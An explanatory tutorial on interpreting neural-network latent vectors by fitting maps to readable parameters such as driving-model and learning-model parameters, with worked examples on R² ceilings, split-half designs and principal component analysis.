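# Linking a model's latent variables to interpretable parameters

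## Latent vectors and readable parameters

A latent vector, which many papers call an embedding, is the short list of numbers that a trained model computes internally to summarise an input, a person or an environment. For example, a model of highway driving may summarise a whole lane change in ten numbers, and everything the model produces afterwards depends on those ten. An engineer who has to approve such a model will want to know what the numbers stand for, but usually nobody can say, because they came out of training and nobody picked them.

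One way to interpret a trained model's latent vector without changing the model is to fit a separate function from the vector to quantities that people already understand, such as friction, speed or the distance a driver keeps from the car ahead. The fitting is mostly ordinary regression. Interpreting the result is harder, because a good fit proves less than it seems to.

### How a model comes to have a latent vector

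The most familiar source of latent vectors is the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder E takes a large input x and outputs a short vector z = E(x). The decoder D takes only z and outputs a reconstruction D(z), so z has to contain whatever information about x the decoder uses. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the difference between D(z) and x. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that pushes the latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction). An engineer can then draw random vectors from this distribution and decode them into new examples.

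Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, examined a variational autoencoder that generates traffic scenarios for testing automated cars. The model was trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German highways. Each manoeuvre is a table of 100 time steps and three columns (time, sideways position and forward speed), and the model compresses these 300 numbers into a latent vector of ten.

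A network that does not reconstruct its input also has latent vectors, in its hidden layers. *An Explainable Physics-Informed Neural Frequency-Response Framework for Shunt-Parameter Identification* (2026) describes a network that estimates the resistance and inductance of a circuit in a vibration damper from the damper's measured response. The output layer computes both estimates from the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer.

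In other models, the latent vector helps determine actions. A policy is a function that picks an action from the current observation. Its designer can give it one more input, a short code for what is particular to the current driver or stretch of ground, and train it together with the encoder that produces the code. The policy then takes the place of the decoder. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for legged robots, works this way, as do some models of human drivers. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar model, in which one encoder receives observations of a physical system and several decoders each receive part of the code and a question to answer, such as how a charged particle will move.

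### Why training gives the coordinates no names

Suppose a trained encoder f and decoder h work well. If we apply an invertible function b to every latent vector, and the decoder first undoes b, the latent vectors change but the output for every input stays the same. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) writes the new encoder and decoder as b∘f and h∘b⁻¹. They are as valid a solution as the original pair, and reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two pairs because it is the same for both.

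Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues give a simple example. A particle has mass m and charge q, but a network could instead store m + q and m − q, in some fixed units. With m = 3 and q = 1, it would store 4 and 2. No information is lost, since half the sum of the stored numbers is the mass and half their difference is the charge. But neither stored number is the mass or the charge, so answering a question about the mass alone requires both.

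The Gaussian penalty does not ensure that each latent variable matches one interpretable parameter, because a standard Gaussian is symmetric under rotation. *DSReg* (2026) notes that a rotation can therefore mix all the latent variables without changing their distribution, so no training objective that depends on the distribution alone can detect the mixing. A vector that blends an object's position with the lighting predicts the scene as well as one that keeps them separate, but changing one of its coordinates to move the object also changes the lighting. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) similarly notes that multiplying an ideal three-number representation by a rotation matrix does not worsen reconstruction but makes the individual numbers meaningless.

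Designers can assign a name to a coordinate in advance. In the highway model, one coordinate encodes the type of manoeuvre, and an extra term in the training objective enforces this. The other nine have no assigned meaning. Naming coordinates in advance works only for distinctions that someone has already labelled.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) presents a theorem for models that compute the probability of each possible answer from the scalar product of an input vector and an answer vector. If two such models give identical probabilities everywhere, and one of them has sufficiently diverse answer vectors, then their latent vectors differ only by a linear map, f(x) = A f′(x), where A is a fixed invertible matrix. A weighted sum of the coordinates in one model is therefore also a weighted sum in the other, with different weights. So it makes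 sense to look for meaning in directions through the latent space rather than in single coordinates, and to try linear maps early. However, the theorem requires exactly equal outputs, which two separately trained networks will hardly ever have.

### Readable parameters, forward maps and inverse maps

A readable parameter is a quantity whose meaning people already know, such as friction or a driver's preferred following gap. It is usually a parameter of a simulator or of a classical model, meaning one whose equations someone wrote by hand.

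A forward map is a function, fitted after training, that predicts readable parameters from the latent vector. Researchers call it a probe when the vector is a network's internal activation. An inverse map produces a latent vector from given readable parameters. Unlike the encoder and decoder, neither map is part of the model, so removing the maps doesn't change how the model runs.

The whole procedure goes as follows.

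1. Collect pairs: run the model on many cases and record, for each, the latent vector and the values of the readable parameters.
2. Reduce the vectors if they are long, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original coordinates with uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them.
3. Fit the forward map on some of the pairs and score it on the rest. The usual score is R², the share of a parameter's variance that the map predicts: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.
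4. Invert: obtain a map from the parameters back to the latent vector.
5. Test whether the model uses what the forward map reads, by changing the latent vector inside the running model and recording what happens to the output.

Mammen and colleagues took their readable parameters from a classical driving model that divides each manoeuvre into three phases: before, during and after the lane change. This gave twelve parameters per manoeuvre, including starting speed, final sideways position and the duration of each phase. They then fitted a separate forward map for each parameter.

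Studies commonly stop after the reduction and inspect a plot instead of completing all five steps. *Autonomous phase discovery* (2026), on finding phases of matter by machine, plots its latent vectors on their two dominant principal components. The vibration-damper study plots its 64-number vectors in the same way and colours the points by resistance and then by inductance. Such a plot can suggest what to fit, but it contains no testable prediction.

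### Three claims that a good fit may seem to support

People who see a high R² tend to draw one or more of these conclusions:

- the latent vector contains the parameter;
- the parameters are enough to rebuild the latent vector;
- the model acts on the parameter.

Each needs its own evidence.

The evidence that the vector contains a parameter is the forward map's accuracy on cases not used to fit it. A parameter that the map predicts well on those cases is decodable. In the highway model, a linear map predicts the speed at the start of the manoeuvre with an R² of 0.94, so the ten latent numbers clearly contain that speed. In the damper study, however, resistance and inductance both change smoothly along the same curve of latent vectors, which suggests that the network had mostly learned one combined tuning quantity. A forward map fitted to such vectors could predict both parameters well even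 though the network had never separated them.

Rebuilding a latent vector from parameters is a much stronger requirement than predicting the parameters from the vector. A vector of 64 numbers can hold a great deal besides two parameters, and a forward map can ignore the rest. An inverse map must supply all 64 numbers, so it can succeed only if the parameters account for all the variation in the vectors. One test is to compare rebuilt vectors with real ones. A better one is a round-trip test, which maps the vector to parameters and back, runs the model on the result, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. An inverse map has been the interesting part of some projects, such as one that trained a network on images of black holes.

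No R² can establish that the model acts on the parameter, because the score depends only on the latent vectors and the parameter values, not on anything downstream. If an engineer cut every connection from one coordinate to the decoder, the forward map's score would not change. As Mammen and colleagues write, "a high R² can coexist with information the decoder ignores". Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, an experiment that changes the latent vector inside the running model. Mammen and colleagues changed one coordinate at a time, decoded the result and measured the physical parameters again. Information counts as used when altering it changes the output as expected from the parameter's meaning. For example, raising the preferred gap should make the car follow at a greater distance.

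An encoder may store information that the rest of the model ignores, mostly because nothing in training prevents it. Inputs leave traces in the latent vector whether or not they help, and training a policy only on how well it acts does not penalize traces the policy never uses. The penalty in a variational autoencoder discourages these traces but does not guarantee their absence.

### Property fitting and order parameters

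Psychologists were regressing known quantities on unnamed coordinates decades before anyone did it with deep networks. Their coordinates came from multidimensional scaling, which places things as points on a map so that the distances between them match people's judgements of how different they are as closely as possible. An ordinary scaling solution can be rotated freely, as *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010) notes, citing Kruskal and Wish's 1978 textbook, because rotation changes the coordinates but not the distances.

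The remedy was property fitting, in which people rate the same things on some outside attribute and the analyst regresses the ratings on the map coordinates. Chang and Carroll of Bell Laboratories documented a program for it, PROFIT, in 1969. Carroll and Arabie (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, class the general approach as "external" analysis, in which the map stays fixed and the analyst uses the regression coefficients to draw the outside variable on it as an arrow. Reynolds, Weeks and Perkins (1987), in *Cdascal*, proposed an alternative because property fitting takes two steps, deriving the map and then fitting each variable into it. The method for latent vectors still has these two steps at its core.

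Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, write the regression as Y = XB + E, where X holds the map coordinates, Y the outside variables, B the coefficients and E the errors. In their map of 13 facial expressions, the coefficients for a pleasant–unpleasant rating are −1.62 on the first axis and −0.63 on the second. The arrow for this rating therefore lies about 21 degrees off the first axis, so naming that axis "pleasantness" would be somewhat wrong. The fit can also be weak. In another of their examples, a two-dimensional map of 60 mental states derived from brain scans, the R² for eight outside variables ranges from 0.44 for emotion down to 0.09 for mind.

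The method remains in use. In *Zooming in on style*, Zhao, Stumpel and colleagues (2023) had 415 people compare the style of 48 painted apples, three at a time. They built a three-dimensional map from the answers and fitted nine rated attributes and three colour statistics to it. The first dimension correlated with smoothness and brushwork, the second with hue, and the third with chroma, or strength of colour.

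A scaling map differs from a latent vector in that no decoder or policy uses its coordinates, such as those of an apple, as input. An analyst can therefore ask what the map contains, but not whether a model acts on it.

In a closer precedent from physics, Wetzel (2017), in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, trained autoencoders on simulated magnets and compared the latent variables with known order parameters. An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in a disordered phase of matter and nonzero in an ordered one. The simplest magnet was the Ising model, a 28 × 28 grid of spins that each point up or down. Its order parameter comes from the magnetisation, the average of all the spins. Wetzel trained a variational autoencoder with a single latent number on 50,000 such grids, without any information about magnetisation. The latent number fell close to a straight line when plotted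 against the magnetisation, and ordinary PCA gave a slightly closer match.

Wetzel accepted any one-to-one function between the latent variable and the physical quantity, linear or not, as long as it preserved the abrupt changes at the phase transition. A second magnet, in which each spin is an arrow free to turn in a plane, needed two latent variables. For this magnet, the length of the latent vector corresponded to the strength of the magnetisation, much as one would expect when the direction of the axes is arbitrary.

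Latent variables can be informative about a system without containing the quantity a physicist would have chosen. *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters* (2017) applied PCA to SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a model from particle physics. The principal components indicated a phase transition but showed no correlation with the known order parameter, the Polyakov loop.

Wetzel's Ising result is also unusually clean because the three claims are nearly equivalent there. The model has one latent number, the magnetisation very nearly determines it, and the decoder has no other input. These conditions rarely hold elsewhere, and when the latent vector has more coordinates than it needs, one claim can be true while another is false.

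### A driving model with three latent numbers

An invented model with three coordinates is enough to distinguish latent vectors from readable parameters. Unlike in a real network, every formula is known, so anyone can check whether a conclusion about the model is true.

The model imitates drivers, and its latent vector for each driver is z = (z1, z2, z3). The readable parameter is θ, the driver's preferred following gap, measured from the average, so that a positive θ means a driver who likes more room than most. Two unrelated influences, u and n, also affect the vector. One might think of u as the brightness of the scene and of n as some passing distraction. All three quantities are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder produces:

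- z1 = 10u
- z2 = 2(0.9θ + 0.436n)
- z3 = 0.1θ

The model's action is a = 0.5·z2, a single number that sets how far the car stays behind the one in front.

An analyst who studies this model has the pairs of z and θ but not the formulas. The coordinate z1 will stand out most because it varies widely between drivers, but it contains no information about the gap and does not affect the action. The model computes the action from z2, which is mostly the driver's preference with some of n mixed in, so the preference affects the action only in this noisy form. The coordinate z3 is a scaled-down copy of θ with no noise, but the model does not use it.

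## Where the readable parameters come from

The analyst in the driving example already has every driver's preferred gap θ. In real projects, a simulator may set the target values, an instrument may measure them, or an analyst may estimate them by fitting a simple classical model to the same behaviour. Simulator settings are exact, but estimates contain errors, which can make a latent vector look better or worse than it is.

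### Values set by a simulator

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation and used it to train a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. Seventeen numbers describe the robot's walking conditions: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for motor strength, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain underfoot. An encoder compresses these into a latent vector of eight numbers. The policy takes this vector, the robot's current state and its previous action, and outputs a target angle for each of twelve joints. The encoder and policy train together by trial and error, with a reward for moving forward smoothly and efficiently.

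A real robot has no access to the seventeen settings, so a second network, the adaptation module, estimates the eight-number code from the last half second of states and actions. This is possible because the same command moves a joint differently on a slippery floor or under a heavy load. The simulator supplies the correct code for every moment, so the module can train by ordinary supervised learning.

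Every latent vector comes with exact target values, which makes it convenient to fit a forward map. However, the simulator redraws the settings during training with probability 0.004 at each step, or about once every 2.5 seconds, so nearly one half-second window in five contains a change. The analyst should probably drop those windows, because they mix two sets of conditions.

Kumar and colleagues point out that some settings may vary together with identical effects on anything the robot can observe, which limits how well friction or payload can be read from the code. For example, once the feet have enough grip never to slip, more friction changes nothing, so nobody could tell a coefficient of 2 from one of 4 from a record of the robot's walking. The encoder receives the settings directly and could still store this difference, but the adaptation module could not recover it. A forward map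 may therefore fit the encoder's code better than the module's estimate of that code.

They also remark that the code need not be correct in a "ground truth" sense, as long as it leads to the right action. Training rewards only the action, so a forward map may predict friction poorly because the policy did not need an accurate friction value.

The code's eight numbers are also too few to hold all seventeen settings. If the settings vary independently, the R² values of linear maps from the code to each setting can add up to at most 8, an average of 0.47, so some settings will probably be missing from the code.

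Kumar and colleagues also tried estimating the seventeen settings directly and giving those to the policy. This version succeeded in 56.5% of simulated tests, compared with 73.5% for the version that estimates the code and 76.2% for a policy that receives the true code. It also did worse than a policy trained under varied conditions without any information about them, which succeeded in 62.4%. They concluded that estimating the settings explicitly was difficult and unnecessary.

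Some newer controllers still estimate physical quantities explicitly. In *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output the external force on a robot's body as three components in newtons. Its input is a 0.18-second history of commands, actions and readings from the robot's own sensors, and its training targets are the forces the simulator applies. In simulated tests with forces of up to 50 newtons, the average error per component was between 1.44 and 2.83 newtons. Under stronger sustained forces, 94.6% of the simulated robots stayed upright for 30 seconds, compared with about 69% when the controller had only an unlabelled latent code.

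This result doesn't really contradict the earlier one. Wang and colleagues kept a latent code of ten numbers with no assigned meaning alongside the force estimate, and three force components are much easier to estimate than seventeen settings. They also tested only one trained network per method. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which one recurrent network produces an unlabelled code and another estimates how a payload has changed the inertia of the robot's torso. The policy receives both.

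### Values measured directly

Outside a simulator, an instrument can sometimes supply the target. Wang and colleagues placed a 5-kilogram dumbbell, which weighs 49 newtons, on a stationary real robot, and the network's estimate settled at 45.9 newtons. They also pulled the robot backwards and then sideways with a spring scale. The network estimated 39.7 newtons when the scale showed 41, and 50.1 when it showed 45. Some of that last difference may come from error in the scale, but the scale and the known weight are at least independent of the network.

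Even here, the fit depends on which quantity is chosen. A payload on a moving robot exerts a force that depends on its acceleration as well as its mass, so the same dumbbell exerts different forces at different moments. If the latent vector contains the force, a forward map to mass will fit worse than a forward map to force. Wang and colleagues also warn that ground contact, terrain and the motors can be confused with an external force, and that "unique identification is not guaranteed".

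A recorded fact, such as who was driving, can serve as a target too. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) computed latent vectors from unlabelled behaviour, including telemetry from Formula 1 cars, and used the drivers' names only afterwards, to fit probes. They were concerned that a latent vector might identify a driver from the situations that driver tends to be in, and contain nothing about how the driver responds to them. To check for this shortcut, they tested on situations absent from training. For Formula 1, they used the Monaco Grand Prix as the unfamiliar track. Their method ranked first on the racing data, although its accuracy was low.

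An analyst can directly measure force, speed or the distance between two cars, but not a driver's preferred following gap. The actual gap also depends on traffic, and someone who commutes through congestion will have short gaps whatever they prefer. To separate the preference from the circumstances, the analyst needs a model of how drivers respond to them.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000, is the standard example. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and Δv, the rate at which the car is closing that gap:

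acceleration = a_max · [1 − (v/v_f)^δ − (g/s)²]

g = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max·b))

Here g is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The exponent δ is usually fixed at 4, which leaves five parameters to describe the driver:

- v_f, the speed the driver would choose on an empty road;
- s₀, the smallest gap the driver accepts when stationary;
- T, the time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead, in seconds;
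- a_max, the maximum acceleration;
- b, the braking rate the driver finds comfortable.

The first part of the formula speeds the car up towards v_f, and the last part slows it down when the actual gap is small compared with g. An analyst estimates the five parameters by searching for the values that bring the computed accelerations closest to a driver's recorded ones.

Sometimes many sets of values match the recordings equally well. Suppose a driver follows another car at a steady 20 metres per second, so that Δv is zero. With s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds, the wanted gap is 2 + 30 = 32 metres. With s₀ = 4 metres and T = 1.4 seconds, it is also 32 metres (4 + 28). No amount of recording at this speed can distinguish the two pairs of values. At 10 metres per second the wanted gaps would be 17 and 18 metres, so recordings at several speeds would help. The comfortable braking rate b has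 no effect when Δv is zero.

An analyst with only the steady recordings would get nearly arbitrary estimates of s₀ and T. A forward map would fail to predict either one, even from a latent vector that contained everything about how the driver follows. A sensible target is s₀ + 20T, the desired gap at 20 metres per second, which the recordings do determine.

More data doesn't help if a driver has no single set of parameter values. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025) point out in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* that the same driver can respond differently to the same speed, gap and closing rate. Someone approaching a slower car may brake gently, hold their speed for a moment, or accelerate to change lanes. A fit that minimises squared error treats all these moments alike and produces an average. If a driver keeps a time gap of 1 second half the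 time and 2 seconds the other half, the estimate may be near 1.5 seconds, a gap the driver never keeps.

Their alternative is a hidden Markov model, in which the driver is in one of several unobserved regimes and switches between them with certain probabilities. Each regime has its own five parameters and noise level. A fuller version adds a second hidden state for the traffic, such as free flow, congestion or stop-and-go, so that a change in the driver isn't confused with a change in the surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues applied this version to HighD, a dataset of recorded highway driving, it separated regimes such as aggressive acceleration and steady following, and showed drivers switching between them.

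A latent vector that summarises a short clip of driving might encode the driver's current regime well. But a forward map to the driver's averaged parameters would score badly, because those parameters are the same for all of the driver's clips. Parameters estimated for each regime would be a fairer target.

### Dezfouli and colleagues: from choices to two numbers

Psychologists fit classical models to choices in the same way. In a common task, the two-armed bandit, a person chooses repeatedly between two options, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. Q-learning, a standard model of these choices, keeps an estimate of each option's value and moves it towards each new reward by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

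Dezfouli, Ashtiani and colleagues, in *Disentangled behavioral representations* (2019), wanted to describe each person in a few numbers without assuming a model like this. Their encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next. It processes a whole sequence of choices and rewards and outputs a latent vector of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. For each sequence, the decoder turns these numbers into the weights of another recurrent network, called the learning network, which simulates the decision-maker by predicting each choice from the previous choice, the previous reward and its own state.

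Training minimises the sum of three losses. The reconstruction loss is low when the learning network gives high probability to the choices the person made. The disentanglement loss pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates. Like the Gaussian penalty in a variational autoencoder, the disentanglement loss can't prevent mixed coordinates. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore added a third term, the separation loss.

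Let u be the log-odds of choosing the first option over the second. The proceedings paper by Dezfouli and colleagues defines the interaction between the two latent numbers as the absolute value of a mixed second derivative:

d = |∂²u / ∂z₁∂z₂|

d is how much the effect of z₁ on the choice depends on z₂. If u = 3z₁ + 2z₂, each number has a separate effect and d is 0. If u = z₁z₂, the effect of one number depends entirely on the other and d is 1. The loss uses log-odds because separate effects can't always be added together on probabilities, which have to stay between 0 and 1.

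To save computation, the training procedure sums u over all trials before differentiating, so opposite interactions on different trials can cancel out. The loss can favour one rotation of the axes over another only because the latent numbers have nonlinear effects on u. If the effects were exactly linear, d would be 0 for every rotation.

Dezfouli and colleagues first tested the method on 1,500 simulated Q-learning agents, each making 150 choices. The agents differed in β, their sensitivity to reward, and κ, their tendency to repeat the last choice whether or not it was rewarded. After training, z₁ corresponded mainly to κ and z₂ mainly to β. Without the separation loss, z₁ and z₂ were each related to both parameters.

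They then changed the latent numbers and ran the generated networks on a fixed sequence in which the agent always picks the same option and receives one reward. Raising z₁ increased the probability of repeating the choice but not the size of the response to the reward. Raising z₂ increased the response to the reward and left the rest of the behaviour nearly unchanged. Changing κ and β in the original Q-learning agents had the same effects. This is strong evidence that z₁ and z₂ correspond to κ and β, because the true parameters were known and the experiment tested whether the networks used them as well as whether they were present.

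The test was favourable, though. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Disentangled behavioural representations* (2019) observed that the number of latent dimensions matched the number of parameters that varied, and that nobody knows the right number for real people. Another asked how well a simple baseline would do, such as cutting the sequences into chunks and applying PCA. Dezfouli and colleagues had also used the held-out agents to decide when to stop training, so those agents weren't entirely held out.

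The real data came from 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy controls. Each person did a two-armed bandit task for snacks twelve times, for 40 seconds each time. Latent vectors from the same person were closer together than vectors from different people. The bipolar group differed clearly from the controls on z₂, and the depression group differed less clearly. The groups did not differ significantly on z₁. Some people with bipolar disorder were closer to the average control than to the average of their own group.

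Simulations with the generated networks suggested that z₂ mostly controlled repetition and that z₁ had a fairly weak effect on the response to reward. These roles are the reverse of those in the simulated data, but the numbering of latent coordinates is arbitrary. At low z₂, the networks tended to alternate between the options. They also responded more strongly to reward, so the two roles were not fully separated.

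The patient data came with no true parameters for comparison. Estimates of β and κ would have been a doubtful substitute, because people tended to switch to the other option just after a reward, and conventional Q-learning predicts the opposite. Fitting it would still produce a β for everyone, but that number would describe a pattern absent from the data. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had found in an earlier study of the same groups that a recurrent network predicted the choices better than baseline reinforcement-learning models did.

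### Behaviour that no classical parameter describes

*Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, *Nature*, 2025) bears on whether recurrent networks win such comparisons merely because they are large. It compared networks of only one to four units with more than 30 classical models, including Q-learning variants and models of ideal statistical reasoning, on reward-learning tasks performed by animals and humans. All scores came from trials not used for fitting.

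In every animal dataset, a tiny network predicted the choices best. It had two units for monkeys in a task where the better option occasionally switched, two for rats in a two-stage task, and four for mice in a more complicated two-stage task. A network with a given number of units also predicted choices better than every classical model that used the same number of changing quantities to summarise the past.

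The networks have more adjustable weights, about 40 to 80 for one or two units, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in the classical models. To test how much of the networks' advantage came from this flexibility, Li and colleagues generated artificial choices from classical models and fitted both kinds of model to them. The tiny networks did about as well as the model that had produced the data, and no better. Their advantage on real animals therefore suggests that the animals do something the classical models leave out. Li and colleagues identify several candidates, including varying learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices that depends on the animal's current state.

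A latent vector trained on such behaviour may well contain these patterns. A forward map to a classical learning rate could then have a high R² and still miss much of what distinguishes one animal from another, because no parameter on the list describes it.

Different parts of a network correspond to different parts of a classical model. The units in these tiny networks change after every trial, as the estimated value of an option does in Q-learning. A learning rate stays fixed and controls how much those values change, so its counterpart is in the network's weights. It would make sense to fit a forward map from the units to option values, but to look for learning rates in a vector that summarises the whole individual, such as the one in Dezfouli and colleagues' model.

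Classical models still have an advantage when data are scarce. Trained on one subject's data alone, the tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform them. For one mouse, Li and colleagues reduced this from 3,000 trials to 350 by first training a large network on all the subjects, then training the small one to imitate its predictions. Many human studies have only a few hundred trials per person, which also makes estimates of classical parameters noisy.

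### How noise in the estimates limits R²

A driver's estimated parameter t is the true parameter θ plus an estimation error e, so t = θ + e. The reliability of the estimates is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between drivers, Var(θ)/Var(t). In the example model, θ has variance 1, so if the error has variance 2/3, the estimates have variance 5/3 and the reliability is 0.6.

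Now suppose the error has mean 0 and is independent of both θ and the latent vector z. For any forward map f, linear or not, the mean squared error against the estimates splits into two parts:

E[(t − f(z))²] = E[(θ − f(z))²] + Var(e)

A better map can shrink the first part to zero, but the second part stays, because z contains no information about e. R² is 1 − (mean squared error)/Var(t), so it can't exceed 1 − (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.6, except by chance in a small sample. More generally, the R² against the estimates equals the reliability times the R² against the true parameter.

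In the driving example, z3 is an exact copy of θ on a smaller scale. A perfect map from z3 would score 1 against the true gaps but only 0.6 against these estimates. A map from z2 alone would drop from 0.81 to 0.49. An analyst who didn't know the reliability might wrongly conclude that the latent vector was missing much of the driver's preference.

If the reliability is known, dividing R² by it corrects the score. An R² of 0.45 becomes 0.75 with a reliability of 0.6 but 0.9 with a reliability of 0.5, so the correction depends on an accurate reliability figure. Independent noise in the targets affects the map itself less. In ordinary linear regression, it makes the fitted weights less precise but doesn't bias them, so a larger sample improves the weights even though it doesn't raise the ceiling on R².

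### When the latent vector and the estimates share their noise

The ceiling depends on the error being independent of z. This assumption fails when the encoder and the classical model are both fitted to the same trials, which is the easiest study design. If someone with no particular tendency to repeat choices happens to repeat a lot during one session, the fitted κ will be too high. The encoder processed the same session, so the latent vector may well reflect the same chance repetition, and a forward map can use it to predict the error as well as the parameter.

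In the extreme case, a latent coordinate equals θ + e, the true parameter plus the same error that is in the estimate. The map then predicts the estimate with an R² of 1, although the coordinate predicts the true parameter with an R² of only 0.6. A coordinate that contained only e would still predict the estimate with an R² of 0.4, despite having no information about the person's lasting tendencies.

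Testing the map on new people doesn't solve this, because each new person's latent vector and estimate also come from a single session and share its chance features. A map that has learned to rely on such features will still rely on them.

The remedy is to split each person's data in two, compute the latent vector from one half and fit the classical model to the other. Chance variation in one half is then unrelated to chance variation in the other, so the forward map can predict only what the halves have in common. The analyst can also swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the scores.

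Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. The error variance roughly doubles, from 2/3 to 4/3, and the reliability falls from 0.6 to 1/(1 + 4/3), or about 0.43, which is the new ceiling. The analyst can estimate this ceiling from the same data by fitting the classical model to both halves and correlating the two sets of estimates across people. If the errors are independent, this correlation equals the reliability of a half. With a ceiling of 0.43, a cross-half R² of 0.30 would correspond to an R² of about 0.70 against the true parameter. The latent vector also comes from only half the data, so 0.70 may understate the R² for a vector from the full record.

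It is better to divide the data by session than by alternate trials. Alternating would break up the sequences that learning models need, and both halves would reflect the same moods and distractions. In the data Dezfouli and colleagues used, each person did the task twelve times, so six rounds could supply the latent vector and the other six the parameter estimates. For drivers, the halves should come from different trips, because the same traffic jam can affect both halves of a single trip.

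Some studies don't need the division. Mammen and colleagues computed their twelve parameters from the same manoeuvres that their model encoded, but the parameters describe only those manoeuvres, not the driver's habits. If a car happened to start a lane change unusually fast, that speed is the correct target. Chance variation shared by the encoded data and the target inflates R² only when the target is supposed to be a lasting property of the person or the environment.

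Even a highly reliable estimate can be invalid. If a driver alternates between time gaps of 1 and 2 seconds, both halves of the data may give an estimate near 1.5. The estimates would agree closely and the calculated ceiling on R² would be high, even though the driver never keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds.

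## Reducing the latent vector with principal component analysis

An analyst with reliable target values may still have too few of them for the length of the latent vector. The damper network's vector has 64 coordinates, so a linear forward map from it to the circuit's resistance has 65 adjustable numbers, one weight per coordinate plus a constant. With only 50 circuits to fit, such a map can match every resistance exactly. It could do this even if the resistances were randomly shuffled, but it would then fail on new circuits.

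PCA reduces this risk by giving the map fewer inputs. A map from five principal components has six adjustable numbers instead of 65. The weights are also more stable because the components are uncorrelated. When two coordinates are strongly correlated, the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them, so adding a few cases can change the division completely. With two components, the analyst can also draw a scatter plot with points coloured by friction, resistance or any other parameter.

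PCA uses only the latent vectors, so an analyst can include cases whose parameters are unknown. However, it does not choose directions by how well they predict a parameter.

### The calculation

For latent vectors z with d coordinates, the steps are:

1. Centre the vectors: compute their average m and subtract it from each one.
2. Form the covariance matrix S, the average of (z − m)(z − m)ᵀ over all cases. It is a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.
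3. Find the eigenvectors of S. These are directions v of length 1 that satisfy Sv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, they are the principal components v₁, v₂, …, v_d.
4. Compute the scores. The score cⱼ = vⱼᵀ(z − m) is the vector's distance from the average along component j.
5. Reconstruct the vector from the first k scores: ẑ = m + c₁v₁ + … + c_k·v_k.

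PCA finds the direction with the most variance, which is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix S. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀSv. To maximize it under the length constraint, we set the derivative of vᵀSv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero, which gives Sv = λv. The variance along v is then vᵀSv = λ, so each eigenvalue is the variance of its component. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, extend the argument to the later components, each of which has the most variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

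The average squared error of the reconstruction is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues:

E‖z − ẑ‖² = λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d

This follows because the reconstruction leaves out c_{k+1}·v_{k+1} and all later terms. The components are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared length of the error is the sum of the squared omitted scores, and each squared score averages to its eigenvalue. No other choice of k directions gives a smaller average squared error. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the original coordinates, so people usually describe a component by its share of that total.

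Jolliffe and Cadima apply principal component analysis to nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and is a weighted average of all nine measurements, so it represents size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, so it represents an aspect of shape. When the teeth are plotted on these two components, one compact cluster probably corresponds to a known species, and a looser group probably corresponds to a related animal.

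### Variance is not relevance

The teeth differed most in ways that biologists care about. In the driving model from the first section, the largest differences between latent vectors have nothing to do with the preferred gap θ. The covariance matrix of (z1, z2, z3) is:

| | z1 | z2 | z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| z2 | 0 | 4 | 0.18 |
| z3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The total variance is 104.01. The first component is z1, the brightness of the scene, with an eigenvalue of 100. The second is almost entirely z2 (0.999·z2 + 0.045·z3), with an eigenvalue of 4.008. The third is almost entirely z3, with an eigenvalue of 0.0019.

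Because the scores are uncorrelated, the R² of a linear map from several components to θ is the sum of their squared correlations with θ. The squared correlations are 0 for the first component, 0.81 for the second and 0.19 for the third. The table below shows the results of keeping one, two or three components. The last two columns show the results of repeating the analysis after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all three have a variance of 1.

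| Components kept | Share of variance | R² for θ | Share of variance, scaled | R² for θ, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 0 | 63.3% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 99.998% | 0.81 | 96.7% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

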